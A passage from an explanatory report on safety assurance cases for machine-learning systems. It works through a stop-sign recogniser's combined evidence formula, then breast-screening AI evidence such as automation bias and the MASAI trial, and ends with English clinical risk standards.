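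The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work, since a reviewer may want to know who produced a piece of evidence and what interest they had in it. None of the partners volunteered to host the 185 gigabytes of data permanently, but AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to.

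### From the component to the vehicle

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements assigned to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave it to the vehicle's safety process to find the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and divide the requirements among the components. If that process does not account for people lying on the road, even a perfect AMLAS case will not cover them.

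SMIRK's vehicle-level process came from ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, as with the Nimrod's relief valve. For example, a working camera and a correctly programmed network may still fail to recognise a pedestrian. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

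Under ISO 21448, developers analyse what each hazard could lead to and which conditions could trigger it. They then test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. SMIRK's developers tested known scenarios much more thoroughly than they searched for unknown ones. Their scenarios came from a fixed list with small random variations, and they left automated searches for failures to future work. They worked from a draft of the standard; ISO published the final version in June 2022.

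York's later method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), extends the argument to the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage process for systems that can make decisions without direct human control in a complex but known domain. Engineers derive the system's safety requirements by analysing it in its environment. These requirements can then serve as the input to AMLAS, which assumes they already exist. For SMIRK, SACE would put the radar, the brakes and the driver into the same argument as the network. The railway paper adapts SACE for trains still at the concept stage, when changing the design costs least.

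ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on safety-related AI in road vehicles. Adler and Klaes described its planned scope in 2022 and noted its emphasis on arguing safety in an assurance case. ISO published the document in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement than a full standard. A manufacturer could use ISO 21448 to identify situations in which a pedestrian detector might be dangerous, ISO/PAS 8800 to work out what to show about the AI, and AMLAS to organise the evidence.

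### AMLAS for systems that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, as SMIRK's does. A reinforcement-learning program instead learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the method to such programs. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination before running out of energy, without hitting an obstacle or spending more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

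SMIRK's developers had to translate a requirement for the car into one for the network. The delivery vehicle's program controls everything the vehicle does, so its requirements are the same as the vehicle's. The data stage changes more, because a program that learns by trial and error produces its own data as it acts, so there is no fixed data set to inspect. AMLAS-RL replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and an independent team writes the verification plan. Imrie and colleagues apply the old data requirements to the simulator, which has to reproduce real motion accurately and cover the whole operating environment.

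The example is less demanding than SMIRK. The vehicle needs to reach its destination in only 60% of missions, and it is unclear whether the "probability of 0.1" in the collision requirement is an upper limit. All five authors work at York, and one, Richard Hawkins, also led the original guidance. SMIRK is therefore still the better evidence that outsiders can apply AMLAS from beginning to end.

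## A stop-sign recogniser and the arithmetic of combined evidence

SMIRK's developers reported the network's miss rate, the monitor's effect and the limits of the domain separately, but never combined them to calculate how likely a dangerous error was. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) put such evidence into a single formula in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. They work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany, and two of them, Michael Kläs (also spelled Klaes) and Rasmus Adler, are the researchers who objected to checklists for machine learning.

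Kläs and colleagues use the example of a neural network that looks for stop signs in a car's camera images, so that the car stops at intersections in Germany. All their numbers are illustrative, not measured.

### What the target means

A safety violation happens if the network misses a stop sign and the component doesn't flag its answer as doubtful. If the component does flag it, the car can slow down, ask the driver to take over or switch to a trusted fallback. The target is a probability of at most 0.002 that an image of a stop sign leads to an unflagged miss, at a confidence level of 0.9999. If the car judged each sign from one image, a commuter who passes two stop signs a day would have an unflagged miss about every 250 days at the 0.002 limit.

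Safety standards set no failure probabilities for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Kläs and colleagues reply that the inputs themselves depend on chance, because they come from what the car meets on the road. Training almost certainly leaves some faults in the network, and testers can estimate how often traffic will trigger one.

The figure of 0.002 has to come from an analysis of the whole car. Engineers might start from the principle of "positive risk balance", under which an automated car must cause less harm than human drivers do, and work out how much of the remaining risk the recogniser may contribute. If the car also has a digital map of stop signs, the recogniser's target can be less strict.

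### Testing alone

Suppose the car never leaves the conditions its makers built it for. Testers run the network on 100,000 images that represent the stop signs on German streets. They need no images without a stop sign, because they are testing only how often the network misses one.

If the true miss rate were 0.002, the test would produce 200 misses on average, but a lucky sample could produce fewer. A confidence level of 0.9999 means that a network with this miss rate has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The limit on misses follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of misses in independent trials. Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 misses, although an exact calculation would also allow 149.

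The network therefore has to make about a quarter fewer misses in the test than the target allows. A larger test reduces this margin, so with a million images the limit would be about 1,835 misses, only 8% below the expected 2,000. If the network missed nothing, about 4,600 images would be enough.

### Use outside the intended conditions

In practice the car may cross the border into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Let m be the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, and s the probability that the car uses the recogniser outside its operational design domain. The total probability of a miss then has two parts:

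```
inside the domain:    m × (1 - s)
outside the domain:   1 × s

m(1 - s) + s ≤ 0.002

With s = 0.0005:
m ≤ (0.002 - 0.0005) / 0.9995 = 0.0015
```

The 1 in the second line means that Kläs and colleagues count every out-of-scope input as a miss. No test could justify a lower number, because testers cannot draw a representative sample from these inputs, which are infinite in number and include signs that nobody has designed yet. The 1 still seems harsh for French stop signs, most of which the network would probably recognise because they are also red octagons with the word STOP on them.

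A 1-in-2,000 chance of out-of-scope use therefore takes up a quarter of the target. If s reached 0.002, even a perfect network would only just meet the target, and at any higher value no network could.

Kläs and colleagues expect s to grow over time as signs, buildings and road users change, so the assurance case has an expiry date. Without a monitor, a network whose test supports a limit of 0.0012 would stop meeting the target once s rose above 0.0008. Developers can estimate s from the fleet's past locations, recorded images and the rate at which authorities have updated signs. These data are rarely enough, so experts have to add deliberately pessimistic estimates.

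### Credit for a runtime monitor

Let d be the share of the network's misses that the runtime monitor flags. To measure it, testers look only at the images that the network missed. In the example there are about 200 of these, and the monitor flags 85, or 42.5%. Because 200 is a small sample, the lower limit at 0.9999 confidence is only 0.30, and this is the value that enters the formula:

```
m(1 - s - d) + s ≤ 0.002

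With d = 0.30:
m ≤ 0.0015 / 0.6995 = 0.0021
```

The monitor more than makes up for the out-of-scope use, and the network may now miss slightly more signs than the overall target allows.

Measuring d this way avoids the error of multiplying failure rates as if they were independent. If fog makes both the network and the monitor fail, the 42.5% already reflects that, provided fog is as common in the test as on the road.

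The credit also depends on the number of misses studied. A monitor that flags 17 out of 40 misses also catches 42.5%, but its lower limit is only about 0.17. A better network produces fewer misses, so it is harder to prove that its monitor works. The figures in the example are also slightly inconsistent, since a network with 200 misses would exceed the new limit of about 161. To earn the same credit with 161 misses, the monitor would have to flag a little over 70 of them.

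The formula does not account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss, but the car would slow down at every junction. Developers therefore need a separate claim about how often the monitor interrupts normal driving.

### The location check and detectors without credit

The car can also detect some out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues suppose that half of it happens because the car is outside Germany, and that a satellite check of the car's position detects 99% of those cases. The check then detects a share g = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 of all out-of-scope use.

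```
m(1 - s - d) + s(1 - g) ≤ 0.002

m ≤ (0.002 - 0.0005 × 0.505) / 0.6995 = 0.0025
```

More advanced detectors look for unfamiliar images. SafeML, for example, measures the statistical distance between new inputs and the training data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but give them no numerical credit. Testers cannot measure what share of out-of-scope images a detector catches because they cannot get a representative sample of everything outside the domain. They can measure its false alarms and compare it with other detectors on a chosen set of strange images, but neither result shows how often it would catch out-of-scope images on the road. For the location check, by contrast, developers know exactly what it has to detect and can estimate from data how often it will succeed.

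Later work has not removed this obstacle. Fraunhofer IESE has demonstrated distance measures on German traffic signs and on person detection. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), researchers have extended SafeML to images, time series and the inner layers of networks, but setting the alarm threshold remains difficult. A badly chosen threshold can do harm, as when SMIRK's monitor rejected a construction worker who was within the domain.

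### Wrong labels in the test data

The people who label test images make mistakes. Suppose a labeller overlooks a stop sign behind a branch, and the network overlooks it too. The testers will either count the network's answer as correct or leave the image out of the stop-sign set, so the statistics won't include the miss.

Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, so they add the whole label error rate, w, to m. They don't use an average miss rate for mislabelled images because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network as well. A w of 0.001 is half the target. With testing alone, the network must then miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149.

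The table shows all the steps. Kläs and colleagues give the limits on the miss rate and the two counts for testing alone. The other counts follow from the same binomial calculation.

| Evidence in the formula | Limit on miss rate | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | fewer than 149 | 0.0010 | fewer than 64 |
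| Out-of-scope use added | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| Monitor added | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 | about 76 |
| Location check added | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 | about 106 |

Developers can use such a table to decide where to spend money. Halving the number of wrong labels would raise the limit by 0.0005, more than the location check does. They also have to show that their value for w is right. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often several labellers agree. To show at 0.9999 confidence that fewer than 0.1% of labels are wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 9,200 of them without finding a mistake.

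Kläs and colleagues quantify only one data problem, labelling. They also mention biased collection, which could easily have a larger effect, for instance if the photographers mostly worked in good weather.

### Checking the algebra

With all the terms in place, the formula is:

```
(m + w)(1 - s - d) + s(1 - g) ≤ 0.002
```

The monitor term contains a small error. The misses that the monitor catches inside the domain have probability m(1 − s)d, but the formula subtracts md, which is slightly too much. The correct limit after adding the monitor is 0.0021439 instead of 0.0021444, a difference of less than a twentieth of one miss in 100,000 images.

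Including the label errors in the same formula causes a larger problem, because it means assuming that the monitor flags 30% of the misses hidden by wrong labels. Nobody measured this rate, because the testers did not know that those images were misses. Without that assumption, the limit in the table's last row falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011, and the limit in the row above falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0007.

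The confidence level also needs correcting. The limits on m and d each hold with a confidence of 0.9999, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong may be as high as 0.0002. The combined result is therefore guaranteed only at a confidence of 0.9998. If s, g and w also have limits that each hold at 0.9999, the figure drops to 0.9995. Bloomfield and Rushby add up doubts in the same conservative way.

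The statistical remedy is to require 0.99998 confidence in each of the five limits, which in the simplest test would lower the number of permitted misses only from 149 to about 144. Justifying such confidence in s and g is much harder, because they rest partly on expert judgement. An expert with 99.99% reliability would be wrong in only one of 10,000 such estimates, and no expert has a track record long enough to demonstrate that.

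### Images that share a cause

The binomial calculation treats the 100,000 images as independent, but a camera takes many images of each sign as the car approaches it, and dirt on the lens or a low sun can spoil all of them. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses a German collection of 39,209 traffic-sign images that come from only 1,307 series of about 30 images each.

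In the extreme case, the network either recognises a sign in all 30 images or misses it in all of them. The 100,000 images would then amount to about 3,333 independent observations. Even with no misses, these would support a limit no lower than 0.0028, so the recogniser could not meet the target.

Real networks fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between errors on the same sign were 0.1, a standard correction from survey statistics would divide the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The number of permitted misses would fall from 149 to roughly 100.

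Groß and colleagues show how strong the dependence can be. Their network classified series of ten images, each series showing one sign, and misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over all ten images was still wrong in 3.69% of cases. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one vote in 1,000 would have been wrong. They also multiplied the error probabilities of successive images, as if the errors were independent, and the results were highly overconfident. Using the highest error probability in each series was much safer, but so cautious that it could make a system unusable.

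*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers sign recognition on computers built into vehicles. It lists motion blur, partly hidden signs and oncoming headlights among the causes of unstable results. Its software waits until enough images agree, then locks the label and changes it only after strong contrary evidence. This stops the label from flickering, but a wrong label, once locked, will persist across later images and make successive outputs even more dependent on each other.

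The simplest remedy is to count signs instead of images. The testers would then need at least 4,600 different stop signs, and more if the network missed any. The target would also have to be defined per sign. This reflects the danger better, because a car that misses a sign in one image may still recognise it in the next.

Evidence in different parts of the formula can also share a cause. The values of m and d come from the same images, so if those images contain too little fog, both values will probably be too favourable. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes and the different conditions under which each item is valid. It recommends connecting the evidence through explicit claims instead of merging it into one score.

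### The matching tree of claims

Kläs and colleagues provide such claims along with the formula. Applied to the stop-sign recogniser, their structure looks roughly like this, where C stands for a claim:

```
C1  The recogniser is acceptably safe for cars on German streets
    C2  Its developers reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable
    C3  Unflagged misses have a probability of at most 0.002
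        C4  The car's overall safety target justifies the 0.002
        C5  The combined limit is at most 0.002
            C6   Testing: the limit m on the miss rate is dependable
            C7   Specification: the estimate of s is dependable
            C8   Operation: the monitor flags at least the share d
            C9   Operation: the location check detects the share g
            C10  Data: the test images are new to the network,
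                 representative and correctly labelled, or the
                 formula allows for the errors
```

C2 is the ALARP requirement, and C3 adds a limit that the developers must meet even if further improvements are expensive.

Each letter in the formula has its own claim, so a reviewer who doubts a number can see which evidence to ask for. The tree does not show that some claims depend on the same evidence. The objection that 100,000 images show only 3,333 signs is a defeater for C6, but it also weakens C8, because the testers measured the monitor on the same images. A reviewer could easily record the objection under one claim and overlook the other.

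### One average for all conditions

The formula uses a single miss rate for the whole domain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network misses 0.05% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog. If 1% of the images show fog, the average miss rate is about 0.15%. If drivers meet fog twice as often as the testers expected, the average rises to about 0.25%, although the network hasn't changed.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use real images to show the problem with this kind of average. Their object detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people in a collection of driving scenes, or 65.3%. The rate was almost the same in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only five of 22 people, and their method estimates the detection rate there at 25%, with high uncertainty. The large total makes the pooled figure look very precise, and the 22 people in fog hardly affect it.

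Their method keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, updates it with data from operation, and weights it by how often the combination occurs. An engineer can then restrict use in fog or collect more images taken in fog. But Herd and colleagues acknowledge that errors may also cluster within a combination, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Dozens of conditions would produce far too many combinations to collect enough data for each, and the method cannot account for conditions that nobody has listed.

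*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same branch of mathematics, which represents uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. Its example is a traffic-cone detector with 2,334 hits and 106 misses. These counts alone would leave almost no uncertainty, so the method adds some by hand to allow for doubts about the data set. The added uncertainty can cover problems that Kläs and colleagues leave out, but its size is a matter of judgement, whereas a reviewer can check a label error rate by relabelling a sample.

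### Uncertainty wrappers in use

The monitor in the stop-sign example could be an "uncertainty wrapper", which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019. The wrapper treats the network as a black box. A decision tree sorts the inputs by factors such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and each group gets an upper limit on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls such a limit a "dependable uncertainty" estimate. The car can treat the network's answer as doubtful if the limit for that input's group is too high.

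Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to use earlier images, for instance by checking how many earlier answers agree with the current one. For 65.9% of cases, the extended wrapper could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. That rate counts every confusion between signs, so it is not directly comparable with the target of 0.002, but it suggests how demanding the target is. The guarantee may be too optimistic, because the calibration images came from only 392 original series, each of which the researchers altered in 28 ways to simulate different weather and camera faults.

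The same difficulty appeared with real clinical measurements. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied wrappers to networks that identify types of blood cell, using samples from 100 healthy donors with about 65,000 measurements per sample. The wrapper turned the uncertainty about single cells into a range for the share of each cell type in the sample. Wide ranges usually indicated samples in which the network's result was wrong, so an expert would know which samples to check. But some ranges were too narrow to include the correct value. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because measurements from the same blood sample are not independent, and the 2.3 million measurements they used to calibrate the wrapper came from only 33 people. They consider it nearly impossible in practice to collect enough blood samples for independent data.

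This was a case study rather than routine clinical use. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes an industrial project with the engineering company IAV, which applied the method to one of its existing AI components after a series of workshops.

Standards bodies are also working on the subject. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, has been available since January 2024, and Fraunhofer IESE provided the deputy chairman of the group that wrote it. A 30-month German project, described in Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, is supporting the preparation of an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223.

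## Breast-screening AI and evidence about the people who use it

The stop-sign formula counts a flagged miss as harmless on the assumption that the driver or a fallback will deal with it. Whether drivers do so is a question about people, which the third part of Tate's definition of a trustworthy system covers. Breast screening has unusually good evidence about how people work with such systems, because researchers have compared radiologists with and without computer assistance in test rooms, in routine practice and in a large randomised trial.

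Screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. If a radiologist sees something suspicious on the images (mammograms), the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall.

### Computer-aided detection in tests and in practice

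Programs for computer-aided detection (CAD), on sale since the late 1990s, mark suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. Early tests were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read old mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer before their next screening. When reading those 31 women's mammograms, the radiologists identified the cancer 32.2% of the time without the program and 42.1% of the time with it. But with the program they also wanted to recall more of the healthy women, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

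Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities in everyday American practice. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), CAD improved no measure of accuracy. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* mentions one difference, a higher detection rate with CAD for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so.

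The facilities were not assigned to CAD at random, so those that used it may have had less skilled radiologists or different patients. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD provide a partial check. England and Jiang (2015) point out in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* that these radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD. A difference in skill between the two groups of radiologists therefore cannot explain why CAD brought no gain.

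People often perform differently in a test than in their daily work, which radiology researchers call the laboratory effect. One cause is the mix of cases. A quarter of the women in the 2003 test had cancer, compared with about 7 in 1,000 in ordinary screening, counting cancers that appear within two years. The program marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women, so about one in six marked examinations in the test had a mark on a real cancer. With the same rate of false marks in ordinary screening, the proportion would be one in 120 at best. A radiologist who has just dismissed a hundred false marks will probably look less closely at the next one. Radiologists in a test can also recall women more freely, because no healthy woman has to come back for a biopsy.

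The laboratory effect can also make software look better than people. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review that measured performance by AUC, the probability that a mammogram with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than one without. In reader studies, AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. When researchers compared AI with the decisions that radiologists had made in real screening, the two were about equal. AI probably led in the reader studies because the radiologists read less well in the test than at work.

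A developer can check for such effects with mammograms that have the original clinical decision on record. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study designed this way. Radiologists reread screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. Comparing the original decisions with the first rereading isolates the effect of the test setting, and comparing the two rereadings does the same for the AI.

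### Wrong suggestions and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

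| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, with more than 15 years of work on average, still chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the AI suggestion was wrong.

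These percentages do not predict error rates in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against generalising from a simulated system with so many errors. The bias could be weaker in practice, where a mistake has consequences for a patient. It could also be stronger, because users have less reason to be careful with a system that is almost always right than with one that is wrong in 30% of cases. The radiologists also did no readings without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 difficult cases they would have got right on their own.

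*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes that comparison for brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Experience may therefore protect readers from AI errors completely in some tasks and only partly in others, though both studies had very few experienced readers.

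High average accuracy can hide automation bias. If an AI were wrong in 3% of cases and the inexperienced radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be 77.9%. That is less than two percentage points below the 79.7% they achieve when the AI's suggestion is correct, even though they would misjudge four out of five cases in which it is wrong.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. An assurance case therefore needs a claim about appropriate reliance, meaning that users accept correct output and overrule wrong output.

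### The MASAI randomised trial

The strongest evidence about radiologists working with a real AI system comes from the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

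*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The detection and workload figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

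| Result | With AI | Two radiologists | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Radiologists using the AI find more cancers |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | The new procedure does not leave many more cancers undetected |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Screening finds a larger share of the cancers known after two years |
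| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Healthy women do not face more false alarms |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – | The programme needs fewer readings |

The claim about interval cancers is weaker than the two rates suggest. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one, and the researchers had set the limit at 20% worse. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial narrowly met its target. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

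The 20% limit is a decision about tolerable risk. It would permit about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. A hospital that relies on the trial should explain in its assurance case why it accepts this limit.

The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, using rates per 1,000 women, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Per 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found about 140 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 62. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Many would probably have appeared at the next screening, and earlier treatment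 may help those women, but some might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next round of screening would help to settle the question. If the additional cancers were only found earlier, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group in that round.

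These results apply to the software, the reading rule and the radiologists together. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the risk scores, so it does not support a change to the rule, such as letting the software clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist.

The trial used Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). An earlier safety analysis of the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), lists further limits on who and what the results cover. The trial took place at one centre with one type of mammography machine, its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record the women's race or ethnicity. The women's median age was about 54. Sweden invites most women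 to screening every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Performance may differ in another country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined studies of AI used without radiologists and found an average AUC of 0.89. But a new study's result would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96, so the review recommends local validation. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), found about 18% more cancers with AI, which supports the claim about detection in a second population. However, the study was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

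### A branch of the assurance case

For a hospital that wants to adopt the Swedish procedure, the part of the assurance case about its radiologists might look like this:

```
G1  With the AI, readers protect women in this programme at least
    as well as two readers do without it
    C1   Software version, scanners, readers, women invited,
         rule for single and double reading
    Sn1  MASAI, plus a local study of the same outcomes

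    G2  Reliance: readers accept correct output and overrule wrong output
        Sn2  Past cancers with wrongly low scores, hidden in daily work

    G3  Workload: readers stay accurate with fewer colleagues checking them
        Sn3  Readings per examination; misses by hour of the shift

    G4  Training: readers know when the AI is likely to be wrong
        Sn4  The test in Sn2 before training, after it and six months later

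    G5  Disagreement: a conflict between reader and AI gets a proper review
        Sn5  Two-year follow-up of every examination in dispute

    G6  Drift: the hospital notices when performance changes
        Sn6  A fixed set of old mammograms, rerun after each update
        Sn7  Weekly share of examinations with a score of 10, per scanner
```

MASAI gives indirect support for **reliance** (G2). Its results already include the effect of any automation bias among its radiologists, so that bias cannot have been strong enough to cancel the benefit. But the published outcomes do not show how often a radiologist overlooked a visible cancer because the score was low. To find out, the hospital could hide old mammograms in the daily worklist, choosing ones with cancers that the software had wrongly scored low. Airports test luggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-ray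 pictures, and military testers also measure people and machines as a team. A radiologist who finds 14 hidden cancers in a row has shown, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 80% for such cases. One who misses some would need more cases to show the same rate. This test avoids much of the laboratory effect, provided the hidden cases are rare enough not to change how people read.

The 44% reduction in **workload** (G3) is close to the maximum of 50%, which would require every examination to be read by only one radiologist. The figure measures readings, not hours, and a radiologist who knows that no colleague will look at the same images may take longer over each one. If the hospital used the saved time to give each radiologist more examinations per shift, it would also have to check the effects, because MASAI provides no evidence on that change.

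There is little evidence on **training** (G4). Thomas Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment tested none of these measures, so a hospital cannot cite it as evidence that they work. A certificate of attendance also doesn't show that a course changed anyone's behaviour, so the outline repeats the hidden test after six months.

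**Disagreement** (G5) between two radiologists normally leads to a third opinion or a consensus conference. When one radiologist works with AI, the programme needs another rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the examination went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This prevents automation bias in the first readings but doesn't reduce their number. A hospital that follows MASAI's rule has a lower workload, but its radiologists no longer read independently of the AI.

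**Drift** (G6) can come from a new scanner, a change in the women who attend or a software update. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the software on mammograms from Norway. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from about one in eight to one in 15. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. The update is probably an improvement, but it changes which examinations get a second reader, so a hospital with version 2.1 no longer uses exactly the procedure the trial tested.

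Interval cancers give a late and weak warning of drift. At the trial's rate, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 78 interval cancers. If the rate rose by 20%, an ordinary statistical test on one year's data would have only about an even chance of detecting the increase, and the hospital would have to wait two years for those data. The weekly share of top scores cannot show whether more women are harmed, but if it changed suddenly after the hospital installed a new scanner, the hospital would have reason to investigate within weeks.

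### Who writes the case in England

In England, the clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the main documents as a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report.

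The hospital needs its own case as well as the manufacturer's. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to check that the developer complies with DCB0129, consider how staff will use the product and carry out a separate clinical risk assessment. The manufacturer can supply the breast-screening AI's accuracy on each type of scanner and its known weaknesses. Most of the evidence for G2 to G6 has to come from the hospital, because it depends on the hospital's radiologists and working hours. Women in England are normally invited for screening every three years, so a hospital there would also have to explain why results from a Swedish programme with shorter intervals apply.

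Health bodies must currently only "have regard to" the standards, so they may depart from them if they can justify it. A change in the law that took effect in July 2025 allows future versions to require compliance, and another in February 2026 allows that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England has begun revising the standards and in 2025 held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. The groups identified AI governance as a gap and asked for stronger requirements on monitoring after installation. The public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The current version of DCB0160 does not specifically require hospitals to test for automation bias.

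### The Uber test-car death in Tempe

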